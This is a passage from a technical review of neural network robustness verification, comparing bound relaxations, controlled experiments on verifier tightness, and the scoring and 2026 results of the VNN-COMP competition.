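Researchers usually find these radii by repeated trials, which limits their precision. Salman and colleagues stopped searching for the triangle relaxation's radius once the step was below 5% of the radius from a simpler method. Differences of a few percent between the two methods' radii may therefore come from the search.

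Chiu and colleagues instead plot the average proven margin against the radius and mark where the curve reaches zero. That radius can differ from the average certified radius. For example, if one input has a proven margin of 10 − 10r at radius r and another has 1 − 2r, their certified radii are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. Their average margin is 5.5 − 6r, which reaches zero at about 0.92.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

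Most papers report certified accuracy at a fixed ε. Accuracy under attack, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly when attacked, is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The difference between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is used to measure the over-approximation gap.

The table gives the radius for "output below 1.1" at five inputs to the max network.

| Input | True radius | Triangle | Intervals |
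|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

At ε = 0.25, the property holds around four of the five inputs, or 80%. The triangle relaxation certifies 60% and interval bounds certify 20%. A good attack finds the violation near (0.9, 0.9), so the measured gaps are 20 and 60 percentage points. An attack that changes the inputs by only 0.1 misses this violation, so both measured gaps grow by 20 points.

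At ε = 0.05, both methods certify all five inputs, so the measured gap is zero even though their bounds are still loose for most of these inputs. A benchmark with a very small or very large ε cannot distinguish the methods.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, plot certified accuracy against ε and take the area under the curve, which avoids choosing one ε. This area is the average certified radius, provided that an input certified at one radius is also certified at every smaller one. For the five inputs, it is 0.26 for the triangle and 0.15 for intervals, while the true average is 0.46. They point out that the area varies with the network and how it was trained, so it can rank methods only when they are applied to the same network.

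Solver failures also lower certified accuracy, so they can be mistaken for looseness. In an example from *Cascading Robustness Verification*, a linear program certified 14% of inputs and a tighter semidefinite program certified 22%. Running the semidefinite program only on the inputs that the linear program had not certified brought the combined total to 36%. In principle, the semidefinite program should have certified all 36% alone, but its solver did not converge on some inputs.

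### Area and number of unstable neurons

The remaining measures of looseness describe the inside of the network and need no reference. The area of a relaxed ReLU measures how much the relaxation adds, since the ReLU's graph has no area. For an input range [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the areas are as follows.

| Relaxation | Area | With l = −1, u = 1 | Upper bound on max(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | u(u − l) | 2 | 2 |
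| Zonotope | −lu | 1 | 1.5 |
| Linear bounds with lower slope α | ½(u − l)(u − α(u + l)) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Triangle | −½lu | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The triangle has half the area of the zonotope but gives the same upper bound, because that bound depends only on the upper edge, which the last three relaxations share. Relaxations with equal areas can also give different bounds. With this range, the area is 1 for every α, but the lower bound on ReLU(z) − ½z depends on α, as shown earlier.

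A smaller area can give a worse result. In *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) try to prove that the output of a small network stays positive. The network uses the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, and takes inputs between −2 and 2. The pair of lines with the smaller area puts the network's output between −0.079 and 6.073, so the proof fails. A pair with about six times the area gives a range of 0.177 to 5.817, which proves that the output stays positive.

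The pair of lines with the smaller area between them is closer to the sigmoid in the middle but overshoots at the ends. At an input of 2, the upper line reaches 0.935, while the sigmoid reaches 0.881. The other pair touches the curve at both ends, which matters more in this network than being close in the middle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tightness has to be defined for the whole network, by the radius that the approximation allows a verifier to certify. Finding the tightest lines by this definition is a hard optimisation problem.

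Area is also an unreliable measure of the error at a single input. In the earlier example from Li and colleagues, neuron A's triangle has an area of 18 and neuron B's has an area of 8, but B has the larger error at the input where the proof fails.

Counting the unstable neurons takes even less work. A network with none has no relaxation error under linear bounds, and each additional one can add some. But the count treats all unstable neurons alike, even though the triangle's largest vertical error, −lu/(u − l), is 2.5 for the range [−5, 5] and about 0.001 for [−0.001, 5]. The count also depends on the verifier, because loose ranges make stable neurons look unstable. It cannot be used to compare relaxations with the same ranges, because they give the same count, as max(x, y) does with one unstable neuron in every row of the table.

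### Geometric and functional loss

None of these measures identifies the step at which the error arises. For methods that propagate linear bounds, Chiu and colleagues separate two sources of error. Geometric loss arises before the activation, when the verifier replaces the set of values a layer's neurons can receive with a larger set. Functional loss arises when the verifier bounds the ReLUs over that larger set with a linear function that is looser than necessary.

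In the max network, the layer receives the values x − y and y, and the possible pairs form a parallelogram with area 1. The separate ranges [−1, 1] and [0, 1] form a rectangle with area 2, which includes impossible pairs such as x − y = 1 and y = 1. Every linear upper bound that holds on the whole rectangle reaches at least 1.5 at some possible pair, so the looseness of the triangle's bound is geometric loss, which no choice of slopes can reduce.

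On the parallelogram alone, the constant 1 is a valid upper bound, and the gap disappears if the verifier is free to choose it. If the verifier keeps the old slopes, its bound has the form y + ½(x − y) + h. The true output at x = 1, y = 0 is 1, so h must still be ½, and the bound stays at 1.5. The remaining error is functional loss, since the geometric loss is gone.

Chiu and colleagues find that α-CROWN has no functional loss over its boxes, so its looseness is geometric. SDP-CROWN uses a smaller set, but taking its slopes from α-CROWN can cause functional loss. The newer method changes both the set and the slopes.

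Geometric loss is especially large for ℓ2 regions, because the corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. How much this loosens a bound depends on the direction being bounded. If the ball has radius ρ, a single coordinate deviates by at most ρ in both sets, while the sum of all coordinates deviates by up to ρ√n in the ball and ρn in the box.

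A weighted sum turns the ball into an ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid's axes line up with the coordinates and have half-lengths d₁ to dₙ, the factor for a box around it is √(d₁² + … + dₙ²) divided by the largest dᵢ. This factor reaches its maximum of √n when all the half-lengths are equal, but is only 1.01 for half-lengths of 10, 1 and 1.

### Properties proved per unit of time

A complete verifier can make up for a loose bound by splitting, so verifiers are compared in practice by how many properties they decide within a time limit. Suppose a verifier bounds max(x, y) on the unit square by cutting it into smaller squares with side s. The highest bound is 1 + s with intervals and 1 + s/2 with the triangle. To prove "output below 1.25", the triangle needs 9 squares, compared with the 25 that intervals needed earlier. The triangle is therefore faster only if each of its bounds takes less than 25/9,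 or about 2.8, times as long to compute as an interval bound.

De Palma and colleagues use a similar calculation to choose a bounding method during branch and bound. If the current bound is g below zero and each split raises it by i on average, they estimate the number of subproblems as

2^(g/i + 1) − 1.

With i = 0.1, a bound of −1 leads to 2,047 subproblems and a bound of −0.8 to 511. The tighter method is worthwhile if it takes less than about four times as long per subproblem. On easy problems a few splits are enough, so the faster method is usually better.

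The result depends on the time limit, since a slow, tight method may prove little in 10 seconds but more than other methods in an hour. Bunel and colleagues therefore plot the share of properties proved against the time allowed. Runtime also depends on the splitting rule and the quality of the code, so a faster verifier need not have tighter bounds. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) reports the number of subproblems and the share of timeouts alongside the average runtime. In its experiments, computing the hidden neurons' ranges only once, before any splits, made the bounds looser but verification faster.

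### What a fair comparison holds fixed

All methods should run on the same network weights. Even then, a network trained with one method's bounds may favour that method. *Cascading Robustness Verification* warns that certified accuracy can drop simply because the verifier uses a different bound from the one used in training.

Comparisons should use the same inputs, norm, ε and property, and how these were chosen also matters. De Palma and colleagues use a benchmark that used a Gurobi-based method to tune each problem's radius to a set difficulty, so the problems are hard for that method in particular. The networks are robust on every property they test, so the results don't measure how quickly a verifier finds violations.

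All methods should start from the same intermediate bounds, which are the ranges computed for the hidden neurons, because different ranges can reverse which relaxation is tighter. Salman and colleagues separate the effect of the ranges from that of the relaxation by solving the triangle relaxation's linear program once for the last layer only, with ranges from a faster method, and once for every neuron. Jordan and colleagues also report both settings. On one of their networks, the linear program took about 5 seconds on average to bound only the output and about 36 minutes to bound every neuron, so a table that mixes the two settings mostly compares how much computation each method was given.

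De Palma and colleagues tuned two of the solvers they compared to the same average runtime, so that a difference in their bounds reflects the methods rather than the runtime. Because their solvers run on a GPU and Gurobi runs on a CPU, they also tested their solvers on a CPU. Jordan and colleagues list their certified accuracy and runtimes next to figures for CROWN, PRIMA and β-CROWN taken from another paper. The accuracy figures are comparable if the networks and test inputs match, but the runtimes also depend on the machines used.

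## Controlled experiments on how much tightness each method gains

In 2019, Salman and colleagues ran a large experiment that held the networks, images and radii fixed and varied only the method. Fast verifiers such as CROWN gave loose bounds, which had two possible explanations. Their bounds might be much looser than the best bound that the triangle relaxation allows, in which case a better algorithm would help. Or that best bound might itself be loose, in which case the single-neuron barrier would be a serious obstacle in practice.

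### The 2019 barrier experiment

To find out which explanation was right, Salman and colleagues computed the best triangle bound exactly. This requires solving a linear program for each neuron, because each hidden neuron's range must be as tight as the relaxation allows before the solver moves on to the next layer. For ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons, they estimate about 100,000 programs of roughly 10 seconds each, which would take 11 days if run one after another. The whole study needed around 100 million programs and more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

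They compared the result with a fast method by Wong and Kolter, which chooses its slopes by a fixed rule and substitutes backwards. A PGD attack and an exact mixed-integer solver provided the reference values. The table shows results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. Each figure bounds the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies or that are vulnerable at the given ε. The attack gives a lower bound, the solver gives a range (or an exact answer if it finishes), and the last two columns are upper bounds.

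| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Best triangle | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16–13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17 | 4.18–5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| With the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| With the relaxation | 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

In the third row, the best triangle bound lowers the proven percentage from 71.34% to 61.59%. The true percentage is at most 34.37%, which leaves a gap of at least 27 points that no algorithm for the triangle relaxation can close. The second explanation was therefore right for this network.

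The size of that gap is uncertain because the solver ran out of time on many images. It came much closer to finishing on the network in the second row, where the true percentage is between 4.18% and 5.78%. The best triangle bound there is 10.04%, roughly twice the true percentage.

A second experiment measured certified radii on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. On MNIST, the certified radii of networks with ordinary or adversarial training were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attacked radii. On CIFAR-10, they were about 1.5 to 2 times smaller for every type of training. Ten images are too few for a precise figure on any single network, but the pattern held across ten MNIST architectures and four CIFAR-10 ones.

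This experiment also shows how much the hidden neurons' ranges matter. For a small convolutional MNIST network with ordinary training, the fast method certified an average radius of 0.0150. Using a linear program for the output alone raised this to 0.0163, and using one for every hidden neuron as well raised it to 0.0189. About two thirds of the improvement came from the hidden ranges. The attack's average radius was 0.0527, so most of the gap between the certified radius and the attack's radius remained even with the full computation.

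### Why the gap depends on training

At ε = 0.1, the best triangle bound is at least 27 points too high for the adversarially trained network but 2.8 points too high for the one trained with the relaxation. The two networks have the same architecture, so the difference must come from their weights.

Adversarial training uses an attack to alter each training image, then trains the network on the altered images. The loss is computed from the network's actual outputs on these images, so it doesn't include the relaxation's error, and nothing discourages weights that make the bounds loose. Training with a relaxation minimises the proven bound, so a robust network with loose bounds still has a high training loss. This favours weights that make the bounds tight. It also helped the exact solver, which finished within its one-hour limit on the networks trained with the relaxation.

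The difference between the two training methods grows with depth. With adversarial training, the radius from the best triangle bound fell short of the attacked radius by a median of 33% for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 64% for those with nine. With relaxation-based training, the median shortfall was 21% for two layers and 26% for nine. Relaxation-based training penalises the error that builds up from layer to layer, which would explain why depth mattered less with this training.

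On CIFAR-10 the effect of training is less clear. For a small convolutional network, the median shortfall was 44% with ordinary training, 25% with adversarial training and 43% with the relaxation. Compared with ordinary training, the relaxation raised the average certified radius from about 0.008 to 0.078, but the attacked radius grew by almost the same factor, so the relative gap hardly changed.

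Ordinary training does not seem to cause the looseness. Salman and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights, and the certified radii were 2 to 3 times smaller than the radii found by attacks.

Retraining a network for tight bounds can reduce its accuracy. The MNIST network trained with the relaxation at ε = 0.3 misclassifies 39% of unaltered images. Developers who cannot accept such a loss, or who must verify a network they did not train, need a tighter method.

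Salman and colleagues trace the looseness to three sources. The relaxation lets the neurons in a layer take any combination of values within their separate ranges, the error in each range carries over to the next layer, and every unstable neuron adds more error. Most progress since 2019 has come from reducing one or more of these.

### Using all of a neuron's inputs

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested their inequalities on seven networks from ERAN, a public collection, using the first 1,000 test images for each. The table gives the number of images each method proved robust on four of these networks, with the average time per image in brackets. FastC2V starts from DeepPoly, and OptC2V starts from the triangle program. The results for kPoly, a verifier built on k-ReLU, come from an earlier paper, so the table omits its times, which are not comparable.

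| Method | 6x100, MNIST | 9x200, MNIST | ConvBig, MNIST | ConvSmall, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (6 s) | 652 (7 s) | 359 (3 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (9 s) | 392 (57 s) | 691 (16 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| Triangle program | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (25 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102 s) | 398 (105 s) |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 736 | 399 |
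| Not broken by attack | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

From left to right, the columns use ε = 0.026, 0.015, 0.3 and 2/255. The first two networks had no adversarial training. ConvBig was trained using a relaxation, and the CIFAR-10 network was trained using PGD attacks.

FastC2V proved more images robust than the triangle program did on six of the seven networks (all but ConvBig), and was faster on all seven. On 9x200 it proved 85 more images robust in about a fiftieth of the time. A single upper line that accounts for a neuron's separate inputs evidently helped more here than the triangle program's ability to combine two lower lines.

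OptC2V was the slowest of the four methods in this study, taking 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as the triangle program. Across the seven networks, it closed 23% to 46% of the distance between the triangle program and the attack, and possibly a larger share of the true gap. It verified more images than kPoly on five of the seven networks, although it relaxes each neuron separately.

The gain is smallest on the two networks trained for robustness. OptC2V verified 28 more images than the triangle program on ConvBig and 25 more on the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 228 more on 6x100.

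Almost an hour per image is too slow for most uses, but the dual solvers of De Palma and colleagues can handle the same relaxation on a GPU.

### Joint constraints on a few neurons

Joint constraints on groups of neurons reduce the same source of error, but computing them for a whole network can use up the time that the tighter bounds save. Shmuel and Katz measured this trade-off in the verifier Marabou. They compared three ways of computing the bounds before the first split: DeepPoly alone, DeepPoly with joint constraints for a few selected neurons, and DeepPoly with joint constraints for nearly all neurons. After the first split, all three versions used DeepPoly.

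The partial version picks two or three neurons from one layer and derives joint constraints for them. It uses these constraints to tighten the ranges throughout the network and repeats the process up to ten times.

The test consisted of 344 robustness queries on six small, fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of nearly four hours per query. The partial version solved 301 queries, DeepPoly alone solved 202 and the version with constraints for nearly all neurons solved 94. Most of the partial version's advantage over DeepPoly alone came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons. Of the 100 queries on that network, the partial version solved 98, DeepPoly alone solved 33 and the version with constraints for nearly all neurons solved none.

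On easy queries, Marabou was faster with DeepPoly alone, because it did not need the tighter bounds. The average times (619 seconds for the partial version and 751 for DeepPoly) include only the queries each version solved, so the two averages cover different sets of queries. Shmuel and Katz wrote the nearly complete version themselves as a stand-in for existing multi-neuron methods, so its poor result may partly reflect their implementation, which is not an optimised tool such as PRIMA.

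### Cutting planes against other methods

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison from the paper that introduced GCP-CROWN, and PRIMA is among the methods compared. The comparison uses CNN-B-Adv, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs and about 2 million parameters, at ε = 2/255.

| Method | Images proved robust | Time |
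|---|---|---|
| SDP-FO, a semidefinite method | 32.8% | over 25 hours |
| PRIMA, multi-neuron constraints | 38% | 344 s |
| β-CROWN, fast bounds with splitting | 46.5% | 32 s |
| GCP-CROWN, the same with cutting planes | 48.5% | 58 s |
| Not broken by attack | 65% | |

The two methods with the tighter relaxations did worst. β-CROWN starts from looser bounds than PRIMA, but each bound takes so little computation that β-CROWN can split many times. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to the kind of bound propagation that β-CROWN uses, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the cuts. They added 2 percentage points and nearly doubled the time. That gain is small compared with the 16.5 points that still separate GCP-CROWN from the attack.

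### Exact treatment of a few neurons

When fast bounds are combined with splitting, the number of subproblems on harder problems grows so quickly that extra time helps little. Liao and colleagues showed this by running α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network with different time limits. α,β-CROWN combines the optimised slopes of α-CROWN with the splitting method of β-CROWN. The table gives the percentage of images left undecided, with the average time per image in brackets. The last column shows Liao and colleagues' own method.

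| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 10 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Partial mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 500 | 57% (7 s) | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST 8×200 | 1,600 | 56% (7 s) | 54% (1,083 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 53% (6 s) | 50% (1,002 s) | 10% (402 s) |
| CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 28% (4 s) | 20% (373 s) | 11% (417 s) |

With 200 times as long to run, α,β-CROWN settled only 2 to 8 more images in every 100. On the 5×100 network, a full mixed-integer program with a limit of 10,000 seconds proved only 40% of images robust, the same share as α,β-CROWN with a limit of 2,000 seconds.

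Liao and colleagues first run α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, which is enough for the easy images. For the rest, they compute each neuron's range in turn with a mixed-integer program. They keep each program small by encoding only a few ReLUs exactly, with a binary variable for each, and using the triangle relaxation for the others. The tighter ranges carry over to later layers. In a test on the 5×100 network, tightening the ranges in the second layer made the bounds in the third much tighter.

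The method depends on choosing the right ReLUs. Liao and colleagues solve one linear program for the neuron they are bounding and find the ReLUs whose outputs in the solution would be impossible in the real network. They then estimate how much the bound would improve if each of these were exact. On one CIFAR-10 image, four ReLUs chosen this way tightened the ranges in CNN-B-Adv's fourth layer as much as 24 chosen by an older rule based only on the width of a neuron's range and its outgoing weight.

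Two of these networks connect the results with those from 2020. Liao and colleagues' 5×100 and 8×200 appear to be the networks that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call 6x100 and 9x200, with the output layer left out of the count. They come from the same collection and use the same values of ε. On the larger one, the shares of images proved robust were as follows:

- 26% with DeepPoly;
- 31% with the triangle program;
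- 37% with α,β-CROWN and a 2,000-second limit;
- 53% with OptC2V;
- 83% with the partial mixed-integer method.

The first two figures and OptC2V's are for 1,000 images and the others for 100, but about 91% of images survived the attack in both samples, so the comparison is reasonable. The gap between the share of images verified and the share that survived the attack fell from 60 percentage points for the triangle program to 8 for the partial mixed-integer method. OptC2V also did better than α,β-CROWN without splitting, whereas on CNN-B-Adv β-CROWN did better than PRIMA. Whether tighter bounds or more splits work better therefore depends on the network, and a method's rank on one benchmark is weak evidence of its rank on another.

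### Removing parts of the region

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) tightens ranges during branch and bound without a commercial solver. Bound propagation produces many linear constraints as a by-product, and the method uses them to shrink the region each subproblem covers.

Suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1, and the verifier has split on a neuron with input x − y − 0.5. When this neuron is active, x is at least y + 0.5, so x must be at least 0.5 and y at most 0.5. These bounds leave a quarter of the original square. Another neuron, with input y − 0.6, was unstable on the full square, but its input is always negative on the smaller one, so the verifier no longer has to relax or split it.

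The verifier can also remove inputs for which it has already proved the property. If backward substitution shows that the margin is at least x + y − 0.5, any counterexample must satisfy x + y ≤ 0.5. Both inputs are then at most 0.5, and again only a quarter of the square remains.

In the experiments, this clipping consistently tightened the bounds on several benchmarks and could greatly reduce the number of subproblems. It runs on a GPU and is now part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition.

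### Bounds for ℓ2 regions

All the results so far concern ℓ∞ regions. *SDP-CROWN* shows that ordinary bound propagation is much weaker on ℓ2 regions. On ConvLarge, a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, α-CROWN proved 2.5% of images robust, β-CROWN 5% and BICCOS 6%, taking up to 289 seconds per image.

A very simple method did far better, proving 47.5% of images robust in almost no time. It multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers to bound how fast the output can change. SDP-CROWN proved 63.5% robust, taking 73 seconds per image.

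The failure occurs because ordinary bound propagation puts a box around the ball. Suppose a layer has 100 ReLUs whose inputs can be any point in a ball of radius 1 around zero, and the verifier wants an upper bound on the sum of their outputs. The true maximum is 10, reached when every input is 0.1. Each input separately ranges from −1 to 1, so the usual upper line for a ReLU with input z is ½(z + 1). The 100 lines add up to 50 plus half the sum of the inputs. That sum is at most 10 on the ball, so the bound is 55.

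SDP-CROWN keeps the slope of ½ but lowers the constant from 50 to 5. It can do this because a ReLU's output equals ½(z + |z|), and the absolute values of the inputs add up to at most 10 on this ball. The bound becomes 10, which is exact. The constant shrinks by a factor of √n, the largest improvement that the theory allows.

ConvLarge was a favourable test for SDP-CROWN because its training had kept its Lipschitz constant small. Chiu and colleagues found that the method is much less effective on networks without this kind of training. Its ellipsoids must be aligned with the coordinate axes, so they can include many values that the layer can't produce. Suppose two inputs x and y lie in a ball of radius 1, and a layer computes z₁ = x and z₂ = x + 0.1y. The two outputs never differ by more than 0.1, but any axis-aligned ellipse centred at zero that contains the point (1, 1) also contains (1,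 −1), where they differ by 2.

The newer method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted shape. Handling this shape exactly would require solving a large semidefinite program at every step, so the method uses a simpler condition, based on the fact that the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at most the largest sum of absolute values in any row. In a convolutional layer, most of the matrix's entries are zero, so a GPU can compute these sums quickly.

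The table gives the share of images proved robust on five networks whose training did not limit the Lipschitz constant, with average times in brackets. "Best earlier" is the original SDP-CROWN except for CNN-A-Adv, where it is BICCOS.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | Best earlier | Affine-image | With branch and bound | Not broken by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) | 98% |
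| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 13.5% (123 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 14.5% (7 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) | 53% |

The new bounds alone add between 17 and 57.5 percentage points. With branch and bound the gain is between 27 and 63.5 points, but this overstates what the bounds contribute, because the original SDP-CROWN ran without branch and bound. Still, branch and bound cannot explain most of the gain. β-CROWN and BICCOS also use it, with a limit of 150 seconds per image, and neither proved more than 30.5% of images robust on any of the five networks. The simple Lipschitz method proved no images robust.

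With branch and bound, the distance to the attack is 2 points on the adversarially trained MNIST network and between 11 and 14.5 points on the other four. It is at most 2 points on nine networks with small Lipschitz constants, including ConvLarge, so verification at these radii is nearly solved for those networks.

Chiu and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. Optimising the slopes tightened the bounds on the networks with large Lipschitz constants, and keeping the tilted shape tightened them further, but the variants gave almost the same results on the networks with small constants. In these experiments the method kept the tilted shape only for the first layer, so errors from later layers may account for some of the remaining distance.

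### What small networks show about larger models

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. ConvLarge has 2.47 million parameters, while large language models have billions. Even at this size, the 2019 method is impractical. At 10 seconds per linear program, computing the best triangle bound for 65,000 neurons would take over a week per image on one machine.

The number of neurons is nevertheless a poor guide to difficulty. Liao and colleagues include a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, on which α,β-CROWN decided every image in an average of 2 seconds. On the 5×100 network, which has only 500 ReLUs, α,β-CROWN left half the images undecided after an average of 17 minutes. The large network's training had made it easy to verify, but it classifies only 29% of unaltered images correctly. A successful proof on a large network is therefore little evidence that other networks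 of that size can be verified, unless the network is accurate and its developers did not train it for verification.

Some findings should carry over to larger models because they follow from how the methods work. Errors in early ranges will spread to later layers, and a box around a ball becomes a worse approximation as the number of dimensions grows. The measured gains are less likely to carry over, since they vary widely even among small image classifiers, as the results for OptC2V on 6x100 and ConvBig show.

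None of these experiments includes a transformer, the architecture of large language models. Transformers multiply neuron values by one another and use softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The triangle relaxation covers neither operation, so a verifier needs other relaxations for them, and the methods could rank differently on transformers.

Shmuel and Katz's experiments give a small indication that it might. One of their MNIST networks contains ReLUs, products of neurons and softmax. DeepPoly alone solved 10 of the network's 36 queries, joint constraints for a few neurons solved 29, and joint constraints for nearly all neurons solved all 36. This last method needs the most computation and solved the fewest queries overall, but it did best on this network. However, all 36 queries concern a single image, and the network is far smaller than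 any transformer in practical use.

Chiu and colleagues argue that for larger models, the important changes are increasingly changes of meaning, which researchers represent as small movements in a model's internal representation rather than changes to pixels. Euclidean (ℓ2) distance is the natural measure of these movements, so tight ℓ2 bounds become more valuable. However, their experiments still alter only the pixels of small images.

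## What the annual verification competition shows

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared whole tools every year since 2020, on problems from many research groups and some companies. The experiments described so far compare only a few methods on a few networks, and a method's developers often chose the tests. The competition's rankings are good evidence of how many properties each tool can decide in a fixed time, but weaker evidence of how tight a tool's bounds are or whether its proofs are correct.

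### Rules and scoring

Research groups and companies propose benchmarks, each a set of related tasks. A benchmark enters the main ("regular") track if at least half of the participants vote for it. All networks are in ONNX format and all properties in VNN-LIB format, so every tool starts from the same files. The organisers run the tools on rented Amazon servers. Each team chooses one of three equally priced machines, which have either 64 virtual processors and no GPU or fewer processors and a GPU.

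Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each task, usually so that the whole benchmark takes at most six hours. A tool earns 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated" and nothing for "unknown", and it loses 150 points for an incorrect answer. Since 2024, tools have received no bonus for speed.

The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100. A tool's final score is the sum of these scores over all benchmarks, so a benchmark with 12 tasks counts as much as one with 1,080. A score of 100 on a benchmark only means that no other tool earned more points. In 2026, one tool scored 100 on a benchmark where it solved 63% of the tasks.

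### When guessing pays

Suppose a tool has a probability p of being right about a task. Answering is better on average than "unknown" if

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0,

which means p > 150/160, or 93.75%. One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones.

This penalty is mild by the standards of safety work. In the earlier invented example, the unsound verifier B, with 890 correct "holds" answers and 5 wrong ones, would beat the sound verifier A by 8,150 points to 6,000. For A to win, the penalty for each wrong answer would have to be more than 580 points.

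SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, shows that guessing can gain more points than it loses in practice. It samples inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and returns "holds" if those it finds are within the acceptable range. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox had 204 "holds" answers counted as correct and 2 incorrect results of any kind, a success rate of about 99%, which is well above the break-even point. On one benchmark, where 59 of the 60 properties hold, it scored 100, the same as the best sound verifiers.

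The penalty also has a limit, because a tool with a negative total on a benchmark scores 0 there, and its scores on other benchmarks aren't reduced. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives two rankings that differ in how strictly they check counterexamples. In the more lenient ranking, SobolBox had 1,057 correct answers and 437 incorrect ones. Those answers add up to almost 55,000 points below zero across all benchmarks, yet its final score was 529.0. The 93.75% threshold therefore applies only while a tool's total on the benchmark is positive, and a tool that can't solve any task on a benchmark can't lower its score by guessing.

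### The 2026 results

The regular track had 3,373 tasks across 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for the 13 tools.

| Tool | Score | Correct "holds" | Correct "violated" | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
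| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It had no incorrect results and finished close behind α,β-CROWN, which a larger team has developed for years.

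The last column combines two kinds of error. One is a "holds" result that another tool refuted, which is a failure of soundness. The other is a "violated" result with a missing or invalid counterexample, which is much less dangerous because anyone can detect it by running the network. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out, so its 955 incorrect results are poor evidence about whether its proofs are sound.

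The safeNLP benchmark shows how much the penalty can matter. It uses two small text classifiers, one of which recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Each task gives a box that contains the numerical representations of a sentence and its rephrasings, and the verifier must prove or refute that the classifier gives the correct answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 1,080 tasks, proving the property in 418 and refuting it in 662.

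NeuralSAT solved 963 tasks, or 89.2%, but had 86 incorrect results. Its total was 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 points, so it scored 0. Bright solved fewer tasks, 937, but made no errors and scored 86.8. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" on those 86 tasks, it would have scored 89.2 on this benchmark and finished with 1814.7, just ahead of PyRAT in third place.

NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 of the 418 true properties, leaving only 28, so at least 58 of the 86 errors concerned violated properties. The published results do not show how many of these errors were false "holds" answers.

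### Comparison with 2024 and 2025

α,β-CROWN also won in the two previous years, but the places below it depended on how the organisers processed the answers.

| Ranking | Tools | Highest possible score | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as first scored | 8 | 1,200 | α,β-CROWN 1200.0 | PyRAT 1000.8 | Marabou 751.0 |
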